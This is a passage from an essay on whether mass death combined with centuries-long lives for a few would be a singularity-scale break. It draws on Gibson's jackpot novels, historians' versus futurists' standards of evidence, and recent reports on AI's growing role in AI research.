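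This reply is strong for pills and weaker for treatments that need surgery or repeated care. It also says little about how long the poor would have to wait. About 60 million people die each year, so a delay of thirty years would cover nearly two billion deaths, including some that the treatment could not have prevented. Nor do gains in health always spread. Bonnet and colleagues found that Europe's lagging regions were catching up until about 2005, but by 2018 the leading regions were gaining faster, in countries where nearly everyone has health insurance or public care. (Smoking, diet and local poverty also affect these figures, so they are not a direct test of how medicines spread.)

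### Out of sight

If only a few people had very long lives, it might not matter much to everyone else. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made this argument when Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea in 1998. He expected that "most of humanity won't take part" in a singularity, and that if a small group passed beyond our view, the rest would hardly notice.

Benford's reason was that any singularity disappears once one adds a "resistive term", meaning something like friction. Someone who pushes a swing in time with its own motion makes it go higher and higher. In the simplest formula,

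greatest swing = force of the push ÷ (friction × frequency)

so without friction the formula divides by zero and the swing has no limit. Real swings always have friction, and Benford thought that real transformations would always meet breakdowns and failures of supply. The people who had gone ahead would also need food, power and protection from "outraged humanity", so they would still have to deal with everyone else.

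His two claims do not fit together well, because people who were barely aware of the group would not be outraged by it. Vinge objected that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in an email headed *Singularity*, asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once the breakdowns were over. He also distinguished how quickly a change happens to one person from how quickly it happens to a large group.

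Benford was writing about people who leave, whereas people who merely live for a very long time stay and keep their houses, shares and jobs. Suppose a fortune grows 2.3 per cent a year faster than the economy, and each owner divides it between two children every thirty years. The fortune doubles relative to the economy in the time that inheritance halves it, so each heir has the same share of the economy as the parent had. An owner who does not die keeps the whole fortune and has ten times the original share after a century. Spending, bad investments and taxes would slow this, and a government that now taxes fortunes at death could tax them every year instead.

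Offices held for life would be affected sooner. The United States Supreme Court has nine judges, and if each serves for 25 years, a seat falls vacant about every three years. If each served for 250 years, a seat would fall vacant about every 28 years, and many presidents would never appoint a judge. Fixed terms would easily solve this problem. An American president, for example, can be elected only twice, however long they live.

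Dictators have no fixed terms. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years later. A treatment that kept such a ruler healthy could change the lives of tens of millions of people who never received it. Benford's argument does not account for this effect. But even a ruler who never ages has only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting a century if he runs a 3 per cent risk of overthrow each year.

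Very long life for a few therefore falls short of a singularity-scale break in any society that can tax the long-lived, limit their terms in office and eventually share the treatment. Where the long-lived already control the government and most of the property, the effects could reach enough people to count as such a break. But much of the effect would be to keep the same rulers and owners in place, which fits poorly with the idea of a break as the end of the old pattern of human affairs.

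## Mass death and very long life for a few, taken together

Mass death and very long life for a few might together be a break on the scale of a singularity, even if neither would be alone. After a plague that spares farms and power stations, the survivors can often rebuild something like the life they had. And while most people are alive and can vote, they can tax the few who live for centuries and limit their terms in office. But if both happened together, the deaths could remove many of the people who would have kept the long-lived in check, and the long-lived could stop the survivors from restoring the old order.

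The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scale of a change depends on its effects, whatever caused them.
2. The combined case changes who exists, how long they live and who holds power.
3. These changes last.
4. The combined case is therefore singularity-scale.

### An earthquake and a fire

Vinge would reject the first premise because the combined case includes no superhuman mind, but that objection is about what to call a singularity. A harder objection to answer is that causes matter because they help us predict what will happen next. A plague eventually ends, while a machine that can design better machines may keep changing the world for as long as it runs. Their effects could look equally large after ten years but very different after a hundred.

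This is a good reason to count effects over a long period, but not to count something other than effects. If superhuman intelligence is special because the changes it causes never stop, we can look for unceasing change directly and ask whether anything else produces it. Bostrom treats the posthuman condition this way, counting a radical change in the human condition whether it comes from biological enhancement or something else.

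A critic might also say that the combined case is two separate changes, since a plague and a medical discovery could happen in the same year by accident. Whether to assess them together depends on whether they change each other's effects. In San Francisco in 1906, an earthquake broke the water mains, and the fires that followed destroyed far more of the city than the shaking had. Assessing the earthquake and the fires separately would have underestimated the damage. Mass death and very long life for a few have a greater effect together than separately only if the deaths extend the influence of the long-lived, or if the long-lived make the deaths harder to recover from.

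### From 74 to 537

The second premise partly follows from the description of the case, since most people are dead and a few live far longer than anyone has before. But how much has the human lifespan changed? The numbers in this example are stipulated, not forecast. Of 8 billion people, 8 million will live for 1,000 years and everyone else for 73. The average is

(0.001 × 1,000) + (0.999 × 73) = 73.9 years

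Now suppose that a catastrophe spares only those 8 million and 8 million others. The average among the survivors is

(0.5 × 1,000) + (0.5 × 73) = 536.5 years

The average has risen from about 74 years to about 537, past Bostrom's 500-year threshold, but only because nearly everyone with a short life has died. No one lives longer than they would have otherwise. The total number of years that people will live has fallen from 591 billion to 8.6 billion, or by more than 98 per cent.

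The new average is no evidence that people live longer. The example meets Bostrom's definition as worded, but he explains that his thresholds are meant to mark a level of technological or economic development, and killing people does not raise that level.

It may not even meet the letter, because 537 is an average over the people alive, and demographers usually give life expectancy at birth. If both groups of survivors stay the same size and children inherit their parents' prospects, the short-lived need about 110,000 babies a year to replace their dead and the long-lived only 8,000. The average life of those babies is 136 years. (In the year of the catastrophe itself, a life expectancy calculated from that year's death rates would be less than one year.)

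Even so, the average reflects a real and large change in who exists. The share of people who live for ten centuries rises from one in a thousand before the catastrophe to one in two afterwards. A town council that could once ignore such people when planning schools and pensions would no longer be able to, and short-lived workers would compete for jobs with colleagues who had 300 years of experience.

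But with 8 million long-lived people, the average passes 500 only if fewer than about 17.4 million people survive in total, so more than 99.7 per cent of humanity must die. If 80 per cent die instead, the long-lived are only one person in 200, and the average rises to just under 78 years. The jump to 537 therefore adds very little to the argument, because it requires a catastrophe that would probably be singularity-scale even if nobody lived past 80.

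### Who inherits from the dead

The weakest part of the second premise is the claim about power. The Black Death gave western European peasants more bargaining power, because lords had to compete for fewer workers. If 80 per cent of today's people died and 8 million of the survivors were long-lived, the other survivors would outnumber them 199 to 1, and employers would be short of workers. Ordinary people might therefore have more bargaining power after the catastrophe than before it.

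Much depends on what happens to the property of the dead. Suppose that the 8 million own a fifth of everything and all survive, while 80 per cent of humanity dies. The dead leave behind about 64 per cent of the world's property. If governments divide this equally among the survivors, the long-lived still own about a fifth. If survivors buy it in proportion to what they already own, the long-lived end up with about 56 per cent. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from it alone who will be in charge.

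It also matters whether the owners need workers. If machines could bring in the harvest, a shortage of people would give the survivors none of the advantage those peasants had. The premise is therefore true of only some versions of the combined case, and anyone who relies on it has to say which version they mean.

### Gibson's jackpot

The science-fiction writer William Gibson describes one such version in detail in his novels *The Peripheral* (2014) and *Agency* (2020), in which people in twenty-second-century London can exchange information with the past. One of them, the publicist Wilf Netherton, gets to know Flynne Fisher, who lives in a poor American country town some seventy years earlier. He has to tell her about the jackpot, the Londoners' name for a catastrophe between her time and his that killed 80 per cent of humanity over forty years.

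Ploughshares' *Facing the Jackpot with William Gibson* quotes Netherton's explanation of the jackpot. The climate changed, crops failed, water ran short, honeybees and other species disappeared, and a series of diseases spread, none of them quite the one big pandemic. There was no great war. Netherton calls the jackpot "more a climate than an event". Meanwhile, the survivors gained cleaner energy, ways to take carbon out of the air, drugs to replace the antibiotics that no longer worked, and microscopic machines called assemblers. Méndez-García (2020), in *The (Cyber) Center Cannot Hold*, describes the cities that the survivors rebuilt with these machines as efficient, clean and mostly empty.

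To lose 80 per cent of its people in forty years, a population must shrink by about 3.9 per cent a year. Each year of the jackpot would therefore reduce humanity by a larger share than the whole of the Second World War, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed 2.9 per cent of the world's people.

The jackpot also shows how mass death can concentrate power. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2015) writes in *The Peripheral*, a blog post named after the novel, that people who were already rich and well connected were likely to survive, and they became a global ruling class. The rich also grew richer, "there being fewer to own whatever there was", as Netherton says in the passage that Ploughshares quotes. This is the second rule of inheritance from the example above. Since assemblers can make almost anything, the new rulers have little need for a large workforce. Farrell notes that readers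 see hardly any ordinary people in this London, only the powerful and their senior servants.

Very long life is much harder to find. The Rumpus' *The Peripheral by William Gibson* (2014) mentions a device called a Medici that heals almost as if by magic, and Méndez-García describes medical nanobots that travel through the body repairing tissue and organs. The best evidence is Ainsley Lowbeer, who polices the ruling clans. Farrell (2020), in the post *Agency*, calls her very old, but also expects her to die and doubts that anyone will replace her. None of these critics mentions people who live for centuries or a treatment that stops ageing. The novels seem to offer excellent medical treatment to those who can get it, and at least one character has a very long career. This falls short of radical life extension, so the jackpot illustrates mass death and the struggle over power well, but only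 hints at very long life for a few.

A treatment that keeps people alive for centuries may need factories, laboratories and specialists, and after a mass death most of the specialists would be gone. A commenter on Farrell's post calculated that if 85 per cent of 7 billion people died, about a billion would remain, as many as in 1800, when industry was taking off. The commenter thought that might be enough to keep society running, but had searched for a long time without finding a credible estimate of how many people our level of technology requires. The comparison with 1800 offers little reassurance, because people then did not have to make microchips. Gibson's assemblers remove the problem by rebuilding everything. In *William Gibson on the apocalypse* (Dunn, 2020), he admitted that this was "a deliberately hand-wavy piece of sloppy sci-fi", which he needed to have a London to write about.

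### A recovery within one life

The third premise is that the changes last, and the obvious reply is that populations grow back. If 80 per cent of people die and the rest increase by 1 per cent a year, the time they need to regain their old numbers is

ln(5) ÷ 0.01 = 161 years

The recovery would last about five ordinary generations, but less than a sixth of a thousand-year life. A woman who was 40 when the deaths occurred would be about 200 when the population recovered, and could expect to live another eight centuries. If the deaths were the only change, she would live well past the end of it.

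A survivor who lived for centuries might make mass death less of a break in one respect. She would still remember life before it, whereas by 1500 no European could remember life before the Black Death. She could tell her neighbours how the old courts, schools and parliaments had worked, and teach skills that would otherwise exist only in books.

She might not want to restore the old order if she had acquired the houses, land and companies of the dead, since she owned much less under it. By the time there were 8 billion people again, nearly all of them would have been born into a world where she and others like her had been the landlords for as long as anyone's grandparents could remember. The population of the Americas also regained its former size under different owners and rulers, but those owners died and left their estates to heirs, who could divide or squander them.

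Rule by a few may not last, however, and a ruling class that never ages would have more time to fall into conflict. In Farrell's reading of *Agency*, the clans that survive the jackpot would destroy one another if nobody restrained them. They tolerate Lowbeer because she keeps the system stable, and they would stop tolerating her if she tried to improve it. Farrell compares her to the *podestà*, an official whom the feuding families of Genoa allowed to keep order among them. That office eventually faded, and the families went back to fighting.

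But if the long-lived lost power, the old world would not necessarily come back. There are three main things that could happen to the treatment:

- The long-lived keep it to themselves. The division between people with 73 years and people with 1,000 then continues for as long as they can defend it.
- It spreads to everyone. The division disappears, but now the whole of humanity lives for centuries, which would probably be a singularity-scale break without any deaths.
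- The survivors can no longer make it. The long-lived begin to age like everyone else, and the combined case turns into a case of mass death alone.

The third premise holds in the first two outcomes but fails in the third, unless the deaths themselves have done permanent damage. The third outcome becomes more likely as more people die. So the catastrophe has to be large enough to break the old order but small enough to leave the medicine working, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

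### Wonders in an unchanged world

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion could be wrong if the world after these deaths and long lives is much like the old one in the respects that matter most. *The Peripheral* has prompted an argument of this kind.

The Rumpus calls Gibson's later London "post-Singularity", and its technology suits the label. In *The Ironic Transhumanity of William Gibson’s The Peripheral*, the literary scholar Esko Suoranta reads *The Peripheral* as a criticism of singularity stories. Another critic, Veronica Hollinger, had noticed that Gibson's earlier novels tend to end with a radical technological event but stop before its consequences, and she concluded that the consequences were impossible to imagine. Suoranta replies that in *The Peripheral* such events have already happened. Programs fight crime by methods that perhaps nobody understands, people send their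 minds into artificial bodies, and two of the villains can walk through walls. In the life Gibson shows afterwards, a small, corrupt elite still controls the power to make things, and everyone else lives on its terms.

On this reading, technology can be an instrument of change but never guarantees it. Suoranta finds the same attitude in an earlier novel, *All Tomorrow's Parties*, where a character called Boomzilla watches a virtual pop star step out of the computer network as a physical person. He is unimpressed, because the bridge where thousands of people had made their homes has just been destroyed, and that is what will change their lives. This fits fairly well with what Gibson told Dunn, that the hope of a sudden technological rescue is most popular among the very wealthy.

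Boomzilla's reaction supports the first premise, since he judges the two events by what they do to people rather than by how astonishing they are. But Suoranta's reading also counts against the conclusion. If the pattern that matters is the power of a rich minority over everyone else, the jackpot strengthened that pattern rather than breaking it, even though it killed four people in five.

Other readers see more change, though they disagree about how good it is. Raven (2014), in *The Spectacle of Disintegration*, stresses that novels rarely show civilisation coming through a near-extinction better equipped than before. He calls this a pyrrhic victory because most humans died, and hopes that only an oligarch could mistake it for a utopia. Méndez-García is more hopeful about the ending, in which the Londoners give Flynne's town knowledge and technology that may help it avoid the jackpot. She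 argues that large changes can begin when individuals receive the power to act. Farrell thinks that nothing really changes even then, because one world remains a toy for people in the other.

A novelist decides how the story turns out, so none of this is evidence of what would happen after a real catastrophe. But to judge whether Gibson's future counts as a break, we have to say which pattern has to end. Requiring an end to the domination of the many by the few is too strict, because that pattern also survived industrialization, which then wouldn't count as a break either. A fairer test is whether most people's work, families, institutions and expectations continue as before. In Gibson's London, where most of the population has died, they plainly do not.

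The combined case is probably a break on the scale of a singularity if roughly 80 per cent of people die, the life-extending treatment remains available, and the long-lived gain control of most property or government. If ordinary survivors keep control, they can tax the long-lived, share the treatment and rebuild, and the case looks more like a terrible catastrophe with some very long-lived survivors.

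### Four variants

The table compares the combination with each of its two parts alone, and a sudden version with a slow one. "Deaths" means that 80 per cent of people die while industry survives, and "long life" means that 8 million people will live for 1,000 years. In the two combined variants, the long-lived all survive, gain control of most property and do not share the treatment. "Suddenly" means within a year, and "slowly" means over forty years, as in the jackpot.

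Forty years falls within an ordinary lifetime, so the slow variant can still pass the test of speed if we date the break from the deaths. It would be too slow if we dated the break from its causes. Gibson told Dunn that if the jackpot is coming, it has already been happening for at least 100 years.

A slow change is easier to see coming, but people may do less to stop it. Bostrom cites Jared Diamond's idea of "creeping normalcy", in which a society accepts, in barely noticeable steps, an outcome it would have fought if it had arrived all at once. Slowness also gives the survivors time to keep their technology working and the new owners time to secure what they have taken. The slow variant therefore meets the criteria of speed and unpredictability less well than the sudden one, but may meet the criterion of permanence better.

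| Criterion | Deaths only | Long life only | Both suddenly | Both slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Passes | Partly: plans change at once, but the long lives take decades to show | Passes for the deaths, partly for the long lives | Passes at forty years, fails at two centuries |
| Size | Very large, though survivors may keep much of their way of life | Very large for the few, small for most others | Very large | Very large |
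| Reach | Almost everyone | Few people, unless the long-lived already hold power | Almost everyone | Almost everyone |
| Unpredictability | High: nobody knows which institutions will survive the year | Low | High | Moderate: people can revise their forecasts as they go |
| Change in what humans are | None | Disputable, and for only 1 person in 1,000 | Disputable, and for only 1 survivor in 200 | Disputable, and for only 1 survivor in 200 |
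| Permanence | Doubtful: numbers recover in about 160 years | Likely, but much of what lasts is the old order | Likely if the survivors can still make the treatment | Somewhat likelier, since technology and owners have time to adjust |
| Singularity-scale? | Doubtful | No, if other people can tax the long-lived and limit their power | Probably | Probably, though people might disagree about when it happened |

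## Why historians and futurists judge the same evidence differently

Whether the combined case is a break depends largely on what happens after the deaths. A historian would want to wait a generation or two and then look at wills, tax rolls and election results. A futurist would try to judge in advance from the death rate and from who controlled the life-extending treatment. They could agree on every fact known at the time and still disagree about whether it was a break, because the historian thinks the most important facts are not yet available.

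### Waiting for the consequences

Historians have to wait because their tests, such as Sewell's and Stearns's, depend on whether a change lasted and how far it spread. In 1972 the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai said of the 1968 Paris student uprising that it was too early to tell, according to a later explanation by President Nixon's interpreter that Arbesman reports in *The Slow Work of Making Sense of History*. The remark had been taken to be about the French Revolution, nearly two centuries earlier. Even four years is a long wait for anyone who has to act.

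Arbesman also compares two summaries of the twentieth century from the CIA's *World Factbook*, one published in 2001 and the other in use at the end of 2025. Both list the world wars, the Depression, the end of the colonial empires and the Cold War. The main event missing from the later version is the onset of the AIDS epidemic. A quarter of a century of hindsight may change such a summary less than historians would expect, or the editors may have left most of the old text unrevised.

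The historian's method also fails for the largest possible break. If an asteroid killed everyone, no historian would be left to study the consequences. Even when people survive a break, the people living before it most need to know whether it is coming, because they may still be able to prevent it or prepare.

Predictions of such breaks have often been wrong, though, including those made by historians. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the American historian Henry Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. In 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. In 2005 Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United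 States it is now about 92 per cent.

### Ian Morris and the turkey

Ian Morris told 80,000 Hours that the reaction was mixed when he extended his index of social development into the next century. The kindest response from professional historians was that such work makes history interesting to a wider public but isn't really serious.

He traces this attitude to the nineteenth century, when history became a university discipline. The new professionals worked from documents in government archives and looked down on writers such as Voltaire and Adam Smith, who had grand schemes of how societies develop. Historians who discuss the future still risk looking like amateurs. They also have two better reasons to object. No evidence exists for things that have not happened, and historians have often forecast badly when they advised governments. Morris gives the example of experts on Iraq who encouraged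 its invasion. (He adds that his colleagues' scepticism tends to evaporate when they share the adviser's politics.)

Morris accepts that these objections have force, but he argues that historians should work out how to test projections against one another rather than refuse to make any. One way is to make a projection from an earlier date using only what people knew then, as Birchenall does when he calculates what someone in 200 BCE would have predicted.

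He also tells a story about a turkey that worries every morning that something terrible will happen. After three hundred or so good days it decides that it is safe, and the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, describes how the turkey's confidence would grow. After n good days and no bad ones,

chance that the next day is good = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This gives 92 per cent after ten days and 99.7 per cent after three hundred, so the turkey is most confident on the morning it dies.

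Morris concludes that we should start from long-run trends instead of assuming that the world will stay as it is. He thinks a future like the present but with better gadgets is so unlikely that we can dismiss it. As a boy watching *Star Trek*, he noticed that the characters could cross the galaxy but still had the social order of a 1960s television studio, with a middle-aged white man in charge and a black woman answering the phones.

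But the turkey example is at least as much of a problem for people who trust trends. If the turkey had recorded its weight, the curve would have risen smoothly, and no number of further measurements would have revealed that it would be slaughtered. To foresee that, it needed to know why farmers keep turkeys. Morris partly accepts this, since he wants forecasters to study the forces that drive and disrupt trends, and he points out that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries. Historians know a great deal about such disruptions, so forecasting suffers when they don't take part.

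### Four positions and three questions

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about the history of technology and only partly about AI. They leave aside whether the transformation would be good or bad, and describe four positions:

- Strong transformationalists think that a profound transformation is inevitable. Vinge and Kurzweil are the main examples.
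- Weak transformationalists think it is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is possible. Bostrom holds this view.
- Weak sceptics, such as Modis, also make long-range forecasts but use different curves.
- Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict so far ahead.

People's positions depend on how they answer three questions. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could we recognise it? How far ahead does it make sense to predict? Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stall? Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove any of the answers.

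The sceptics are probably right about how far ahead to predict, which is partly a choice about how much error to tolerate. Whether a machine is intelligent matters less here than it may seem, because if it designs better computer chips, the effects are the same whatever philosophers call it. Some of the sceptics' evidence is also out of date. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI trained on human behaviour would mostly replicate it, but GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's models now generate some of their own training data and look for strategies not found in human examples.

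Whether progress speeds up is at least partly measurable. Fisher and Severini describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up everything depending on them. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation. If innovations grow faster and make further innovation easier, the result is a singularity. They cite a study which found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research, may be halving about every 13 years. Since

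rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 per cent a year, just to keep progress steady. AI that can do research might increase the effort far faster than that. But it would also use up the easier discoveries sooner, so productivity might fall faster too. Forecasters can therefore agree about the past 13 years and disagree about the next 13.

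Fisher and Severini put a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists, who have to defend an answer to all three questions. They also warn that believing AI will inevitably transform the world can help make it happen, because companies and governments that believe it will race to build AI first. Historians don't have this problem, since nothing they write can change what happened in 1789. But Fisher and Severini also blame universities for dismissing questions about very long periods and leaving people in the technology industry to discuss them without much academic criticism.

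### The odds of living at the decisive moment

In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argued that we should doubt any claim to live at a decisive moment before looking at the details. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in space, and deBoer thinks we should assume that our own time has no special place in history. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years in all and that one person lives for 100 of them. That life covers

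100 ÷ 300,000 = 0.033 per cent

of human history. (He wrote 0.33 per cent.) It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell inside it, and people are naturally inclined to overrate their own time. He allows that we could live at a special moment, but says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that this calculation works only for events that are equally likely in every year. Nuclear weapons were never as likely to appear in 184,500 BC as in the twentieth century. He distinguishes three ways in which events can be spread over history:

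| Events occur in proportion to | Example | Share that falls in our time |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03 per cent in one lifetime |
| People | The greatest playwright | 7 per cent among those alive now |
| Technical and economic progress | The most important invention | About 15 per cent in deBoer's lifetime so far |

In Farnam Street's *copernican principle*, the astrophysicist Richard Gott explains that most people live in populous centuries, and that more people make more discoveries. He concludes that someone who assumes they are typical should expect to live in a time of many discoveries.

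Alexander's last figure needs the most care. World output has roughly tripled since deBoer was born, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. Alexander counts growth proportionally, so a tripling long ago counts as much as a tripling now, and calculates that about 20 per cent of all growth happened in deBoer's lifetime. A similar calculation for productivity gives 15 per cent, which he adopts. Two changes as large as farming and industry have happened so far, so he doubles that 15 per cent to get a chance of about 30 per cent that another comes within a lifetime.

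The 20 per cent figure depends on where history starts. A tripling accounts for a fifth of all proportional growth only if the economy started at around half a trillion dollars, about 240 times smaller than it is now. If it started with 5 million foragers, each living on the equivalent of $400 a year, the same tripling accounts for about 10 per cent. The calculation also uses only two past transitions. Even so, the result is hundreds of times larger than deBoer's.

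Alexander adds that any such starting estimate should give way to what we observe. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is only about 0.05 per cent, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should ignore that number. DeBoer also accepts that evidence can outweigh the odds, so they differ mainly over how much of it they need. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

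Someone who starts out thinking a break has a 0.033 per cent chance of coming will think it as likely as not only after seeing evidence that is about 3,000 times more likely if the break is coming than if it isn't. For someone who starts at 30 per cent, evidence a little over twice as likely is enough. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the same AI news is as evidence, yet only one of them will conclude that a break is coming.

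deBoer's reply, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, argued that progress had already slowed. An American who travelled from 1910 to 1960 would find that most homes had running water, electricity, a refrigerator and a car, while one who travelled from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of the same things. This is a good argument against treating history as one smooth exponential climb, but part of it depends on how one measures change. By deBoer's figures, the share of babies who died in their first year fell from about 15 per cent to 2.6 per cent in the first period, and then to 0.6 per cent in the second. The first fall saved many more lives per thousand births, but the two are fairly close in proportion, since the rate fell nearly sixfold and then more than fourfold.

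He also objected that people in the 1810s, 1860s and 1910s had as much reason as we do to think they lived in extraordinary times. By his own account of the century after 1870, many of them were right. If three successive lifetimes each had a 30 per cent chance of another transition, there is a 34 per cent chance that none would include one. The absence of a third transition so far is therefore weak evidence against Alexander, though anyone who confidently announced one in those years would have been wrong.

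### Historians who expect novelty

Professional training doesn't determine which side people take. The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, warns that historical analogies often comfort people because the ending is already known. For example, people who compare the present with the age of fascism know that fascism lost. Hiroshima gets less attention from those who compare the AI race with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Tooze worries that people who expect history to repeat itself will underestimate how new their situation is.

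Tooze thinks the Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison for AI because the government paid for the bomb, whereas AI companies depend on enormous private fortunes and risky borrowing. A colleague of his noted that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Tooze could see this difference only by comparing the two, so his argument is against ending the comparison once one has found a resemblance.

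Earlier in 2026, Tooze, in *Chartbook 451 What times are these?*, described a panel in Berlin where sensible colleagues proposed remedies based on past successes while he wondered why anyone assumed that precedent still applied. He quoted the historian Niall Ferguson, who had taken up another historian's question, "Are we the horses?" The number of horses on American farms fell from about 20 million around 1915 to 1.6 million in 1974, after engines took over their work. Ferguson finds it quite plausible that he is in the position of a horse midway through that decline. This is also an analogy, though a much less comforting one, and it is incomplete because people, unlike horses, can vote, own machines and change the law. Tooze doesn't claim to know how AI will affect the economy, only that the range of possible answers is enormous.

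The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, admits that it is odd to look to history for the effects of something that has never existed, but he still finds it useful and recommends looking at several episodes. Electrification took a long time to bring benefits, productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the later boom from information technology faded after about ten years. Each episode, taken alone, would lead to a different forecast.

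Some technical experts expect more continuity than Tooze does. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity and the internet. They consider it important but expect its effects to take decades, because companies, professions and governments change slowly, however quickly the models improve. Institutions were slow to adapt to earlier technologies too, but that history would be a less reliable guide if AI could do much of the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting old software or retraining staff.

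### Google's steady index

These habits of judgement shape a current dispute over the growing use of AI in AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers read the same figures as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software. If the first group is right, Good's intelligence explosion may be close.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. The news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed work from a person. It also reports that an index based on 92 tests rose by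 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, a 30 per cent increase that was not statistically significant. After six months at the higher rate, the index would be less than two months ahead of its old trend. DeepMind attributed the new model Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

AI can write most of the code for a research project without speeding up the project much. If writing code takes a fifth of the time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would still take 80 per cent as long, so work would go only 25 per cent faster. People at DeepMind still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong.

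The share of code changes that people handed over entirely to AI rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. What this implies depends on the curve one draws through the two points:

- On a straight line, AI would handle every change by early 2035.
- If the share keeps growing by the same percentage each month, that happens in 2028.
- On an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 per cent, the share reaches 90 per cent in early 2030.

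Two points are not enough to determine which curve is right, so a forecaster has to rely on some idea of why the share is growing. A historian might reasonably refuse to draw any curve.

A month and a half later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited. He told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, had contributed to Google's faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). GoogleWatchBlog reports that AI agents now control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run their own experiments, though no automatic process yet produces a new version from start to finish. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that in the same interview Kavukcuoglu also credited decisions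 made six or seven months earlier and insisted that there had been no big sudden change.

The report and the interview are compatible, because AI can help to build better AI without making overall progress measurably faster. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about a model released after the report. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will care most that the feedback loop has begun to form, while someone who wants to see consequences first will care most that the index has barely moved from its trend. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, but in *Gemini 4 Argon* he found nothing in the report to make him think "Singularity Real Soon Now".

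### What would change their minds

The table applies the different standards to AI. The requirements follow from each person's or group's arguments, and the dates are rough estimates.

| Whose standard | What would have to happen | How soon anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion | AI progress speeds up clearly and keeps speeding up, by more than extra money and computing power can explain | One or two years |
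| Hanson | The world economy starts to double every few weeks instead of every fifteen years or so | Within a year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Companies and governments change almost as fast as the models do | Several years |
| DeBoer | Daily life changes as much as it did between 1910 and 1960 | Decades |
| Historians who use Sewell's test | Lasting structures, such as wage labour or schooling, give way to something else | About a generation |
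| Historians who use Stearns's test | The change reaches most regions of the world | A generation or more |

The forecasters' requirement will soon be tested. For a study released in October 2026, the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. If DeepMind's index is still close to its old trend in late 2027, their forecast will look much too early. If the index has risen steeply without a matching increase in computing power, calling AI research "normal technology" will be harder to defend.

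The pace of AI research alone would not tell a historian whether a break had occurred. Research could speed up tenfold while hospitals, schools and building sites took years to change. Or today's models could stop improving but keep spreading for forty years, until most people did different work from their parents. An index of AI progress would stay flat, yet a historian in 2070 might still date a break to the 2020s.
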